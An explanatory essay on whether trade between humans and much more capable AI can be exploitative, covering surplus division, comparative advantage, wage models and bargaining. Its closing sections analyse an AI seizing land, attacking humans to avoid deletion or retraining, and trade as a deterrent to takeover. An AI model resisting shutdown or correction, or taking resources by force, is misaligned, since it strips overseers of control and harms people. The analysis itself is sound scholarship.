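# Mutually advantageous exploitation in trade between humans and superior AI

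## What it means to exploit someone who gains from the deal

Mutually advantageous exploitation is exploitation in a trade that both sides accept and that leaves both better off than no trade would have. The standard examples involve only humans, such as a sweatshop whose wages are low but better than anything else its workers could earn, or a trader who sells generators at inflated prices after a natural disaster. In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued that a merchant may sell corn at the going price even in a port close to famine. But he thought a merchant acts unjustly if he charges the captain of a distressed ship 5,000 pounds for an anchor that usually sells for 100, even though the captain is glad to have it.

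The same worry applies to trade between people and much more capable AI systems. Such a system might pay people more than anyone else would and still keep nearly all the value the trade creates. Judging whether that would be exploitation, and how much it would matter, depends on ideas that philosophers and economists developed for trades between humans.

### Taking unfair advantage

To exploit someone, in the moral sense, is to take unfair advantage of them for one's own benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) distinguishes this from the innocent sense in which a chess player exploits a weakness in an opponent's defence. The benefit separates exploitation from other wrongs. A hospital that works its interns long hours for low pay may exploit them because it benefits, whereas doctors who merely insult medical students abuse them. Profiting from another person's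 need is not enough to count as exploitation. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* points out that a surgeon who charges a reasonable fee for a life-saving operation does not exploit the patient, even though she can hardly refuse.

Some philosophers leave unfairness out of the definition of exploitation. In *Exploitation* (1995), Allen Wood defines exploiting a person as making use of her through some vulnerability, which is usually degrading but not wrong by definition. Vrousalis (2018), in *Exploitation*, traces the wrong to domination, where one party profits from having power over another, and he accepts that some exploitation is therefore fair. Ordinary usage seems to combine power and unfairness. Ferguson's *What exploitation is* (2026) finds that experts and the public largely agree that exploitation means using power to secure an unfair advantage,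 often against a background of injustice. Unfair advantage alone is enough to state the puzzle.

Harmful exploitation, such as coercive sex trafficking, leaves the victim worse off than she was before and than she was entitled to be, so it is easy to say what is wrong with it. The wrong is harder to identify when the victim gains. Suppose a hiker lost in the desert meets a man who asks $1,000 for a bottle of water. She buys it and survives. She understood the price and would agree to it again, and the man did nothing to strand her there. Most people still think he wronged her, even though she would have died if she had not met him.

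Exploitation can be a feature of a single transaction, like the sale of the water, or of a structure, meaning rules and institutions that let one group profit unfairly at another's expense. Karl Marx thought capitalism was exploitative in the structural sense, and some feminists say the same of traditional marriage. Both views can apply to a case from Malmqvist and Szigeti's *Exploitation and Joint Action*. A woman newly arrived in a country, with few other ways to earn a living, agrees to keep house for an elderly man. He tells her openly that the work will be hard and the pay very modest, and he spends much less on her than other domestic help would cost him. On the transactional view, the problem is that he could have offered her more and didn't because he didn't have to. On the structural view, it is whatever leaves migrant women with so few choices that some accept offers like his. Both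 diagnoses can be right, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, when a structure leaves people open to exploitation, the gains still go to some person or group, not to the structure itself.

### The parts of a trade

Suppose the lowest price the owner of a used television would accept is $50, and the highest price a buyer would pay is $100. These are their reservation prices. The $50 difference between them is the surplus, the total gain the trade creates. At a price of $75, each side gains $25. At $95, the seller gains $45 and the buyer gains $5, but the buyer is still better off than without the trade. Both sides benefit at any price between $50 and $100, so knowing that both benefit isn't enough to determine which price is right.

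A party's outside option is the best it can get if this trade does not happen, and it limits what the party will agree to. If a shop down the road sells the same model for $60, the buyer will not pay this seller more than $60, however much he wants a television, and the surplus from this sale shrinks to $10. The man with the bottle can ask for so much because the hiker has no other seller to turn to.

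A baseline is the situation we compare with a party's position after a trade, and much of the argument about exploitation is about baselines. Suppose a hardware shop raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 after an unexpected blizzard, and a customer buys one because it is now worth more than $30 to her. She is better off than if she had not bought it, but $15 worse off than if she had bought it at the usual price.

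Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, thought that the exploiter in a mutually advantageous deal does not gain at the other party's expense, so the exploited party has no grievance. He called such exploitation a free-floating evil, bad for no one in particular. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies with the shovel example. Feinberg's claim looks right if the only alternative to a sale at $30 is no sale. But the shopkeeper could also have sold the shovel at $15, and compared with that sale, he gained his extra $15 at the customer's expense.

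The customer counts as harmed only if harm is measured from the fair price, and that baseline needs a justification. In an example from Vrousalis, two people live off common land and earn 5 units each. One of them encloses the land and hires the other, who now produces a surplus of 96. The owner keeps 95 and the worker gets 1, so she ends up with 6, one more than before. Had they shared everything equally, each would have 53, so she is also 47 short of an equal share. The reason for measuring from 53 has to come from fairness, rights, or an objection to domination, because the idea of harm does not supply one. It is clearer to keep the word "harm" for a loss compared with no trade, and to describe the other shortfall as a loss compared with a fair trade. The exploited party in a mutually advantageous deal suffers only the second.

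### The lease and the cure

The shopkeeper's place could be taken by a superior AI, which is a system, or group of systems, that outperforms humans at nearly all economically valuable work and bargains for its own goals or its owner's. No such system exists yet, and an AI system cannot own property under present law, so for now the other party to the trade is a firm. On Malmqvist and Szigeti's account, a person who sends a stand-in to strike an exploitative bargain is the real exploiter. Likewise, if an AI system merely carries out a firm's wishes, the firm is the exploiter.

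In the lease, a town rents land to an AI for $1.1 million a year. The land is worth $1 million a year to the town in any other use and $1 billion a year to the AI, so the deal creates a surplus of $999 million a year. The town's income from the land rises by a tenth, but its gain of $0.1 million is only about 0.01% of the surplus. The AI gets the remaining $998.9 million.

In the cure case, an AI sells a patient a life-saving treatment for $150,000. The treatment costs the AI $10 to supply. The patient has $200,000 in savings, and if she cannot borrow, that is the most she could pay, which makes it her reservation price. The surplus is therefore $199,990. She survives and keeps $50,000 of that surplus.

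| Trade | Seller's reservation price | Buyer's reservation price | Price | Surplus | Gain to the weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | $50 | $100 | $75 | $50 | no weaker side; $25 each (50%) |
| Desert water | about $0 | $1 million | $1,000 | about $1 million | hiker, $999,000 (99.9%) |
| The lease | $1 million a year | $1 billion a year | $1.1 million a year | $999 million a year | town, $0.1 million (0.01%) |
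| The cure | $10 | $200,000 | $150,000 | $199,990 | patient, $50,000 (25%) |

The desert water row uses the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's assumption that the hiker values her life at $1 million, which gives her 99.9% of the surplus. If the exploiter were always the party with the larger share, she would be exploiting the man with the water. In the cure example, the patient's share depends on how her life is valued. It rises from 25% to about 85%, at the same price, if her life is also valued at $1 million instead of at what she can pay. The lease may look unfair because the town gets so little, but the hiker gets almost all of the surplus, so some other standard of fairness has to explain what is wrong with the sale of the water.

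Both examples assume that the AI uses no force, fraud or manipulation. Force here means coercion, which is threatening to make someone worse off if they refuse. A man who demands $100 a week from a shopkeeper for not bombing her shop coerces her, unlike one who offers to clean it for the same price. Winding back a car's odometer from 90,000 miles to 50,000 before selling it is fraud. Manipulation means getting agreement by playing on a weakness in someone's judgement. Even without any of these, the weaker party can lack good alternatives, as the patient does because of her illness rather than anything the AI did.

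These things are assumed away because each of them is already wrong. In *The Exploitation of Work*, Berkey argues that if an employer coerces or deceives his workers, or leaves them worse off than they would have been without the job, then the coercion, deceit or harm explains why he acts wrongly, and calling him an exploiter as well explains nothing further. To find out whether exploitation is wrong in its own right, we have to consider jobs that workers accept freely, with full information, and to their benefit, so that only the terms are left to object to. Berkey does not suppose that many real workplaces meet these conditions, and there is no particular reason to expect AI systems to meet them, since they would have ample opportunity to mislead customers they can outthink.

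The lease isolates exploitation better than the cure does, because nobody thinks the AI had a duty to rent the town's land. Berkey discusses a person trapped in a pit and a passer-by who could easily pull her out but first makes her promise him a large sum. The passer-by exploits her, but he also breaks a duty to help that he had before any bargaining began, so it is hard to tell how much of the wrong is exploitation. A seller who could save a dying patient for $10 may well have the same duty. Whether one side already had a duty to trade will matter for the nonworseness claim, which says that a consensual, mutually beneficial trade that harms no third party cannot be worse than no trade. The claim applies only where neither side had such a duty.

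Some philosophers would find little to object to even in the terms of the lease. Ferguson (2025), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, grants that taking too large a share is wrong, other things being equal, but argues that morally valid consent overrides this wrong, so an unfair division cannot be the main thing wrong with exploitation. If Ferguson is right, a critic of the lease must show either that the town's consent was defective or that the lease involves some wrong other than the unfair split.

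### Four verdicts

A single lease is a small thing, but many thousands of them could add up to AI economic dominance, a state in which AI systems control most wealth and production, reached through lawful trade and not by force. A verdict on one trade does not settle whether that whole state is acceptable, and the fact that the law allows a trade does not show that there is nothing wrong with it. Zwolinski (2008) usefully separates questions like these in *The Ethics of Price Gouging*, where he considers three beliefs about price gouging one at a time: that laws against it are justified, that it is morally impermissible even if it ought to be legal, and that it reflects badly on the people who do it. He rejects all three, but someone could easily accept one and reject the others.

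Assessing trade with AI requires four distinct judgments. A trade is legal if the law allows it, permissible if neither side acts wrongly in making it, and fair if each side gets the share of the gains it ought to get. An economy is benign if the people who live in it have good reason, on balance and over time, to welcome it. The cure might be legal and much better for the patient than being left to die, but still unfair. Each of a thousand leases might be legal and even permissible while the economy they produce is not benign, for instance because the towns can no longer manage without their tenant.

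Alan Wertheimer, whose 1996 book *Exploitation* is one of the fullest treatments of the subject, also distinguished the moral weight of exploitation, which is how seriously wrong it is, from its moral force, which is what it gives others reason to do, such as forbid the trade, cap the price or compensate the exploited person. A man who sells bottled water to disaster victims at $12 a bottle may act wrongly, but it can still be a mistake for the state to stop him if nobody would then bring any water.

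These points suggest a sensible order for judging a trade. The first step is to check that the people really gain from it, counting everything they lose by it, because if they do not, the trade is simply harmful and the puzzle disappears. The second is to find out what set the price, since a price pushed up by rival bidders may deserve a different judgement from one pushed up by a patient's desperation. The third is to ask whether the division is fair, and whether the AI, or the firm behind it, is the sort of party that can take unfair advantage of anyone. If the trade is exploitative, the next step is to compare it with no trade at all before deciding whether to forbid it, cap it or compensate for it. Whether the economy is benign should be judged last, because it depends on the combined effect of all the trades.

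## Checking that the humans really gain

David Ricardo's 1817 theory of trade between countries explains why a person who is worse than an AI at everything usually still has something to sell it. She needs a comparative advantage, which means she can produce something while giving up less of other goods than the AI would. Even then, she may gain very little from the trade, and she may have lost far more when the AI arrived.

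### Trading with a partner who is better at everything

Suppose an AI can write 1,000 reports or make 100 designs in an hour, while a human can write 2 reports or make 1 design. The AI is 500 times as fast at reports and 100 times as fast at designs, but it gives up 10 reports for each design it makes, while the human gives up only 2. If the AI needs a design, both gain when it trades the human more than 2 but fewer than 10 reports for one. The surplus they share is 8 reports per design.

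| Price of a design | Human's gain | AI's gain | Human's share of the surplus | Human's income from an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 reports | 0.1 | 7.9 | 1.25% | 16.8 reports |
| 6 reports | 4 | 4 | 50% | 48 reports |
| 9.9 reports | 7.9 | 0.1 | 98.75% | 79.2 reports |

If she wrote reports for herself all day, she would have 16. At the lowest price in the table, she is only 5% better off than that. Comparative advantage doesn't determine which of these prices she will get.

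The same limits apply to her wage. An hour of the AI's time is worth 1,000 reports, so a price of 2 to 10 reports for an hour of her work is 1/500 to 1/100 of the cost of an AI hour. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) points out that the relative price of humans and machines decides who gets the work, so people can keep jobs even when AI is more productive at every task. But this also means her highest possible wage rises and falls with the cost of AI. If an hour of the AI's time costs $2,000, she can earn up to $20 an hour. If the cost falls to $200, she can earn at most $2, even though she designs as well as before and still has her comparative advantage.

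### Where the gain disappears

So far the example leaves out the time the AI spends dealing with her. It has to find her, explain what it wants, check the design and perhaps fix it. Eight reports take the AI about 29 seconds to write, so if dealing with her takes longer than that per design, no terms would benefit both sides and the trade doesn't happen. Steve Newman, who blogs about AI, argues in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that an AI could finish many jobs in less time than it would take to explain them to a person.

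The problem gets worse as the AI gets faster. If it became ten times as fast at both tasks, the range of acceptable prices would still run from 2 to 10 reports, but 8 reports would now take it only 2.9 seconds. Some of the dealing would speed up too, but not the parts that tie up the AI at human speed, such as talking her through a change. The time spent dealing could never make the lease not worthwhile, since its surplus is $999 million a year, but it could rule out a great many small jobs.

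Something like this may already affect how firms divide work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps in which a person has to check what the AI produces before the work goes on. Suppose an AI finds some data, analyses it and drafts a report. One check at the end covers all three steps. If a person took over the analysis because she had the comparative advantage in it, the AI's work would be split into two parts, each needing its own check. The firm may do better to leave all three steps to the AI. The paper's finding that AI performs a given kind of step more often in workflows where it also performs the neighbouring steps is consistent with this. A superior AI would probably check people's work instead, but handing work back and forth would still take time and effort.

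A trade can make someone better off without giving her enough to live on. Suppose food, rent and fuel cost the human designer 20 reports a day. At a price of 2.1 reports per design she earns 16.8, which is more than the 16 she could produce alone but less than she needs. She needs at least 2.5 reports per design, so whether she can live by her work depends on how the surplus is divided. Suppose instead that the AI's own demand for land and energy raises her cost of living to 100 reports a day. Even at 10 reports per design, which would give her the whole surplus, she would earn only 80. She would still be better off trading, but she would also need savings, property or public support.

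### Better off than when?

Suppose a worker earned $30 an hour before AI systems began to compete for her work. The most she could earn elsewhere now is $5, and an employer offers her $6. She gains $1 an hour by accepting rather than refusing, and this is the figure that matters when she decides whether to take the job, or when a government considers whether banning it would help her. Measuring what has happened to her since AI competition began requires comparing the offer with her old wage, which shows a loss of $24 an hour.

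These figures assume that prices have stayed the same. If AI had made everything she buys 80% cheaper, her $6 would buy as much as $30 used to, and she would have lost nothing. But her rent may well not fall with other prices, since AI cannot produce more land where she lives. Strictly, the second comparison should also use what she would earn today if AI had never arrived, which could be more than $30 if wages would have risen anyway.

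The no-trade baseline also assumes that a party that refuses to trade can go on supporting itself, as a country does in Ricardo's model. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that this makes sense only if both sides own themselves and can choose to be left alone. Horses never chose to trade with their owners and could not opt out, so the theory did not apply to them when cars replaced them. Human workers do own themselves, but being left alone is of little use to someone with no land, tools or energy of her own. She would not even have that option if the AI could take what it wanted, and *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* warns that it might prefer this to trading.

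If 1,000 workers in the same position as the woman offered $6 all accept, they gain a total of $1,000 an hour compared with refusing, but they are still $24,000 an hour worse off than before the AI arrived. Refusing would not bring back the old wage, even if they all refused together, because their former customers could go on buying from the AI. We therefore can't tell from their taking the job whether they have gained from the AI's arrival.

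Sometimes the workers' own trades cause the loss. Suppose an AI company offers 1,000 translators $100 each to correct its system's mistakes, and each set of corrections improves the system enough to cost every translator $1 in future work. A translator who refuses gives up $100 to save herself $1, so each of them has good reason to accept. But if they all accept, each receives $100 and loses $1,000, ending up $900 worse off even though each sale benefits the translator who makes it.

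Whether a loss like the $24 is a wrong depends on how it came about. If the AI simply offered her customers a better deal, she has lost to ordinary competition, as candle makers did to electric light. She had no right to keep those customers, and she may have won some of them from somebody else in the same way. There may be good reasons to help her, but her competitors don't owe her the old wage. It's different if someone violated her rights, for instance by unlawfully copying her designs to undercut her, or by using fraud to close the other firms that might have hired her. Part of the fall from $30 to $5 then results from wrongdoing, and any gain from the wrongdoer's offer should be measured from what she would be earning if nobody had wronged her, not from $5. The same goes for the landowner who encloses a common and then hires the neighbour who used to live off it.

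If nobody could treat the disease before the AI came, the patient who buys the cure is better off on either baseline, because she would have died then too. But suppose a hospital used to treat it for $20,000 and closed after the AI attracted its other patients. She still gains from buying the cure at $150,000, but she is $130,000 worse off than if the hospital had stayed open.

Whether the town gains from the lease depends on whether "the town" means the landlord or each household. If the town has 5,000 households, its gain of $0.1 million a year comes to $20 per household. If the AI's demand for land across the region raises rents by $2 a month, a household that rents its home pays an extra $24 a year and loses overall. The lease is still a good deal for the town as landlord, because refusing it would not lower the region's rents.

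### Does comparative advantage protect human income?

The economics blogger Noah Smith thinks people might gain from trading with superior AI. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that computing power will always be limited, so using it for one purpose means giving up another. In his example, some amount of computing power can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000 or, in the same time, engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor can provide only a $200 appointment, but she has nothing better to do with the hour. It therefore makes sense for the AI to do the engineering and the doctor to see the patient. If AI also makes society very rich, Smith adds, people may pay her extremely well.

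The example depends on the price of computing power. If the computing power for an appointment costs $2,000, a patient who chose the AI would pay that much for an appointment worth $1,000, so the human doctor gets the job at any fee below $200. If new chips bring the price down to $700, the AI appointment leaves the patient $300 better off, which the human doctor cannot match even by working for nothing. She loses all her patients once the price falls below $800. Newman's reply to Smith, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, raises the related objection that people will not want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon succeeds more often. Several poor operations cannot replace a good one, so low pay makes up for bad work much less easily than for slow work.

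Smith argues that if computing becomes cheap, the greater abundance will make society richer and increase the demand for AI, so society will give up more by diverting AI to lesser uses. Newman asked him by email why a society that cared only about wealth would not put all its spare resources into building more AI. Smith replied that turning energy into computing power might remain difficult, and cited Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Newman thought people would then build more factories of the existing kind, and Smith agreed.

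By the end of their exchange, which Newman published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Newman and Smith agreed on most of the argument. If something limits the resources that can go into making more AI, people should have plenty of work. A government could create such a limit by restricting the energy that data centres use, or it could distribute wealth so that people didn't need jobs. If none of this happened and AI replaced every human skill, many people could become destitute. They still disagreed about whether the limit would arise naturally, and Newman did not expect it to.

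When Smith republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that he had claimed only that well-paid human work was possible. He thinks the main economic danger is that AI will take up the land and energy people need. He explains the fate of horses the same way. Their food had become cheaper, but the city land and human care they needed had become more valuable in other uses. He notes that markets have done something similar to people, as in India in the late 1800s, where growing cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions. Landowners who sell to the highest bidder in such conditions may be competing in the ordinary way, but a government that could prevent starvation and lets it happen does wrong, whoever owns the land.

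Smith expects governments to step in before AI starves anyone. He may be right, but as Newman observed, this prediction is about politics and does not follow from comparative advantage. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues more broadly that the theory does not determine wages, the number of jobs or the distribution of gains. Predicting these requires models with more assumptions.

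### What the models imply for wages

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models the period up to 2030. It assumes that AI takes over only cognitive work, that different tasks complement each other, and that the supply of capital expands slowly. It attaches no probabilities to its scenarios. In the most extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the economy is 32% larger than it would be without AI. Pay in cognitive jobs is 11.5% lower than without AI, while pay in all other jobs is 34% higher, because the growing economy still needs electricians and builders. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

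Labour's share of income, the fraction of total output that goes to workers, falls from 60% to 45% in this scenario. Because the economy is 32% larger, that 45% equals about 59% of the original output. If labour's share would otherwise have stayed at 60%, workers as a group would receive about 1% less than without AI, with large gains for some and large losses for others. The income of capital owners would rise by about 80%.

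Wages in general can even rise while labour's share of income falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, assume competitive markets and constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output). They prove that wages are highest at one particular labour share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When labour's share is above that level, automation that reduces it raises wages. They estimate that labour's share is above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, and that its decline accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. These estimates come from economies that depend on human workers, so they are weak evidence about an economy that could run without them.

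*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives separate conditions for AI to lower wages and to lower labour's share of income. Both depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms switch between labour and AI when their relative cost changes. More AI lowers labour's share if σ is above 1, but it lowers wages only if σ is above 1/α, where α is the weight of ordinary capital, such as buildings, in production. If α is one third, more AI both raises wages and lowers labour's share for any σ between 1 and 3. Labour's share is therefore the wrong measure of whether people gain, though it may matter for fairness or political power.

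All these models leave work that only humans can do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens when no such work is left. He assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work, that computing power grows without limit, that markets are competitive, and that production has constant returns to scale. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must keep increasing for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, and hospitality may be supplementary.

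Humans and AI do not specialise as Ricardo's countries do, because if only humans did some kind of bottleneck work, their limited numbers would hold back the whole economy. AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, with or without human help, and leaves only some supplementary work entirely to people. Nobody can then earn more than the cost of the computing power that would replace them. The human designer can earn at most 10 reports an hour, which is the cost of the 36 seconds of computing the AI would need to make the same design.

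In Restrepo's basic model, the value of a unit of computing power settles at a fixed level, so wages stop growing while the economy keeps expanding. This contradicts Smith's claim that AI's time becomes ever more valuable as AI becomes more abundant. Smith's claim fits better with an extension of the model where AI also does scientific research. As knowledge grows, each unit of computing power produces more, and Restrepo's equation for output implies that the value of human work in production also rises, so wages could increase without limit.

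Labour's share goes to zero in both versions. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that the world's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. On those figures, ten billion people would supply about one part in 10²⁶ of the total computing power. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* also concludes that labour's share will probably approach zero, but takes no position on whether wages will rise.

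Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group cannot lose from this. Suppose a representative 1% of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before it. With constant returns, they would produce 1% of what all workers used to earn. The rest of the economy would lose what they produce now, which in a competitive market equals their current wages. A competitive economy already allocates workers to maximize output, so the move cannot increase total output, and their current wages must be at least as high as the old ones. John Roemer's test of fairness also imagines a group withdrawing from the economy, but the group takes a share of the economy's assets as well as its own labour.

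This argument fails if people need anything scarce besides labour and computing power. Workers in the zone would need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this, but replies that the combined income from labour, land and other such resources would still rise. This would help the town in the lease, which owns land, but a worker who rents her home and owns no such resources could still lose.

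The baseline matters here too, because Restrepo's proof compares full automation with no automation. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to his paper, doubt that workers would gain by moving from today's partly automated economy to a fully automated one, and call his conclusion "much less assured" than he makes it sound. They also question his assumption of constant returns, since materials such as rare earths could limit growth whatever AI can do. Even if total wages rise, some workers can lose a great deal. In Restrepo's model, when computing power is plentiful, people whose skills were scarce see their pay drop suddenly once AI can do the last of their tasks. The worker whose pay fell from $30 an hour to $6 could be one of them, even while workers as a group earn more than ever.

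Restrepo's assumption of competitive markets also matters a lot for the designer. If many AI systems competed for her designs, they would bid the price up to nearly 10 reports, whereas an AI without rivals could offer her 2.1. With competition, she would receive almost the whole surplus from every trade, though her share of total income would still be close to zero.

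## What decides how the gains are divided

The town gains at any rent above $1 million a year, and the AI gains at any rent below $1 billion. The rent they agree on depends on bargaining power, the ability to move a price towards the other side's reservation price. An AI that can outthink every human negotiator probably has a lot of bargaining power, but cleverness is only one source of it and often a minor one. With the same AI and the same land, the rent could be just above $1 million or more than $900 million, depending mostly on whom else each side could deal with.

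### Four rents for the same land

Suppose there is one AI and one suitable town, and the AI makes a single offer that both sides know is final. The land already earns the town $1 million, so an offer of $1,000,001 leaves it a dollar better off. A town that cares only about money accepts, and the AI keeps practically all the gains. The $1.1 million in the lease is slightly more than the AI needed to pay. If the town could make the final offer instead, it could ask for a dollar less than $1 billion. Likewise, an AI selling the cure would take the whole surplus if it knew exactly what each patient could pay and charged her that amount, $200,000.

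If neither side can make a final offer, they might split the surplus equally. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems in 1950 that gives this result for the lease. His solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, each measured against what that side would get if the talks failed. With a rent of r million dollars, the town gains r − 1 and the AI gains 1,000 − r. The product (r − 1)(1,000 − r) is about 100 at a rent of $1.1 million and 89,900 at $900 million. It peaks at about 249,500 when the rent is $500.5 million, and each side then gains $499.5 million.

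The equal split assumes that both sides value their gains in proportion to money. A poor town may care much more about its first million than its hundredth, and so be more anxious to keep the deal. If the town's benefit grew only with the square root of its gain, the same calculation would give it a third of the surplus, for a rent of $334 million. Later versions of Nash's solution give each side a weight for its bargaining power. When both sides value gains in proportion to money, each side's share of the surplus equals its weight, so a rent of $1.1 million implies a weight of about 0.0001 for the town. Neither version shows whether the split is fair.

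Suppose three AIs want the site, which is worth $1 billion a year to one, $900 million to another and $600 million to the last. In an open auction, bidding stops just above $900 million, when the second AI drops out. The rent therefore depends on how much the runner-up values the land. If the runner-up would pay only $5 million, the town gets about $5 million, even though the winner would have paid $1 billion. The bidders must also be real rivals. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, note that copies of one system that share the same goals and can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker. A thousand such copies bidding for the town's land would therefore count as one bidder.

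Finally, suppose one AI needs one site, and 50 towns have land that suits it equally well and already earns each of them $1 million a year. A town that asks for $2 million loses the AI to a town that asks for $1.9 million, and the undercutting continues until the rent is barely above $1 million. A town with better land can charge more, but only as much more as the AI would gain by using it. If the AI could make $1 billion a year on the best site and $970 million on the next-best, which rents for $1 million, it would pay at most $31 million for the best one.

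| Setting | Rent per year | Town's gain | Town's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI makes a final offer | just above $1 million | almost nothing | about 0% |
| The two sides split equally | $500.5 million | $499.5 million | 50% |
| Several AIs bid, and the runner-up values the site at $900 million | just above $900 million | about $899 million | 90% |
| Many towns compete for one AI | just above $1 million | almost nothing | about 0% |

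Competition helps the humans only when the AIs are the ones competing, whether they are buying or selling. Rival AIs that all offered the cure would push its price down towards $10, while patients bidding for scarce doses would push it up. There are billions of workers and many thousands of towns but perhaps only a few AI systems with separate goals, so it would be unwise to count on competition among the AIs.

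The table also shows that a low rent can have different causes, so knowing the rent is not enough to identify the cause. A town might get $1.1 million because the AI made it a take-it-or-leave-it offer, or because 49 other towns were willing to accept less.

### Waiting, walking away and holding firm

Few offers are final, so it matters who can wait. Suppose the two sides negotiate a lease for a single year. The AI makes the first offer, and if the town refuses, the town makes the final offer a year later. By waiting, the town could get almost the whole surplus of $999 million. If it values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, the AI has to offer about $900 million to get an agreement now. If the town has urgent debts and values next year's dollar at only 30 cents, about $301 million is enough.

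If the town makes the first offer and the AI makes the last, the AI's patience matters instead. An AI that values next year's dollar at 99 cents would rather wait than pay more than about $11 million. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) expects a superintelligent AI to be very patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. That seems plausible, though an AI racing a rival to finish a project could be less patient than the town.

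Outside options change what each side loses if the talks fail. If another tenant would pay the town $200 million, Nash's solution raises the rent from $500.5 million to $600 million, although the other tenant never gets the land. With no other tenant, if the AI could make a profit of $990 million on a site elsewhere, the rent drops to $5.5 million.

A town can also gain by limiting in advance what it can accept. If its charter forbade leases below $400 million, and nobody could amend the charter in time, the AI would have to pay at least $400 million or give up the site. This fails if the AI has a good site elsewhere or can commit itself first, for example by building its systems so that they cannot raise an offer. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) groups patience, commitment and speed of action together as bargaining power. He assumes that an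 AI's bargaining power grows with its capability, but does not derive this from his model.

### When the AI could take the land

So far the town could always refuse and go on earning $1 million, because the AI had no way to use land it had not rented. This matters because, as Mohseni points out, bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if bargaining failed, which can be less than it had before the two sides met.

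Suppose the AI could seize the land at a cost of $20 million a year in guards and legal penalties. It would never pay more than that in rent, because seizing the land would be cheaper. If refusing means losing the land, the town will accept any rent above zero. Nash's solution gives a rent of $10 million, but an AI that could make a final offer might pay $100,000, leaving the town $900,000 a year worse off than if the AI had never come. This would be coercion, which the lease example excludes. Competition can also weaken the town's position without any threat. If AI systems elsewhere buy up the energy that local farms run on, the land's next-best use earns less, and the town will accept a lower rent.

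Mohseni works out when an AI that does not care about people would still agree to terms that leave them at least as well off as they were before AI. Suppose people need 10% of the world's resources to live that well, and this is also enough to keep human labour and institutions going. If the fight itself would cause the AI no losses, such terms exist only if the AI would lose more than 10% of its output without human help. If the AI needs no human help, such terms exist only if people could inflict a loss of more than 10% of what it could produce with all the resources. A fixed amount of damage is a smaller fraction of a more capable AI's output, so the threat of damage gives people less leverage as AI improves, unless their ability to do damage grows too.

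### Why repeated trade might keep the peace

Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think that trade itself could give an AI a reason not to take what it wants. They begin with an AI whose goals conflict with people's. Under present law the AI is property, so the company that owns it may delete or retrain it at will, which gives the AI a reason to resist. They model the conflict as a game in which each side can leave the other alone or attack, aiming to disable it permanently. Switching the AI off counts as an attack.

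| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The humans and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither attacked. A contract not to attack would not solve this, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce the contract.

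Courts can enforce ordinary sales, though, so Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. In their contract game, the buyer and the seller have 1 each if there is no sale. If there is one, the buyer gets goods worth 6 to her and pays 3, so each ends up with 3. Without courts, a party that cheats gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. With courts, the cheating party has to pay damages and ends up with only 2, so both sides do better by keeping the bargain.

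Each sale gives each side a payoff of only 3, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 sales, each side has 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this does not guarantee peace, because if each side expects the other to attack, both should still attack. They hope that granting AI systems these rights early would show that people intend to trade. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar game, in which the peaceful outcome disappears once an AI expects to do at least as well by confronting people as by cooperating.

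The figure of 1,667 depends on the generous assumption that an attacker ends up with a total of 5,000 whenever it attacks, forfeiting everything it earned by trading. If it could keep those earnings, it would compare the attack only with the trade still to come. An AI that knew when it would stop needing human labour would then have a reason to attack at that point. Salib and Goldstein avoid a related problem by assuming that the game has no fixed last round.

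They also leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of sales needed. This is true only if the discount is very small. An endless series of payments of 3 is worth more than 5,000 today only if the AI discounts each round by less than 0.06%. At 0.1%, the whole series is worth 3,000, so no number of sales would be enough. The objection is less serious if sales happen very often, since even an impatient AI would discount very little from one second to the next.

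### How strong can the AI be?

Salib and Goldstein apply their model to moderately powerful AI systems, with abilities roughly at human level, allowing a wide margin on both sides. People cannot reliably control such a system, but it risks heavy losses if it fights them. A superior AI might fit this description, because an AI that outperforms people at work may not be able to defeat them without heavy losses.

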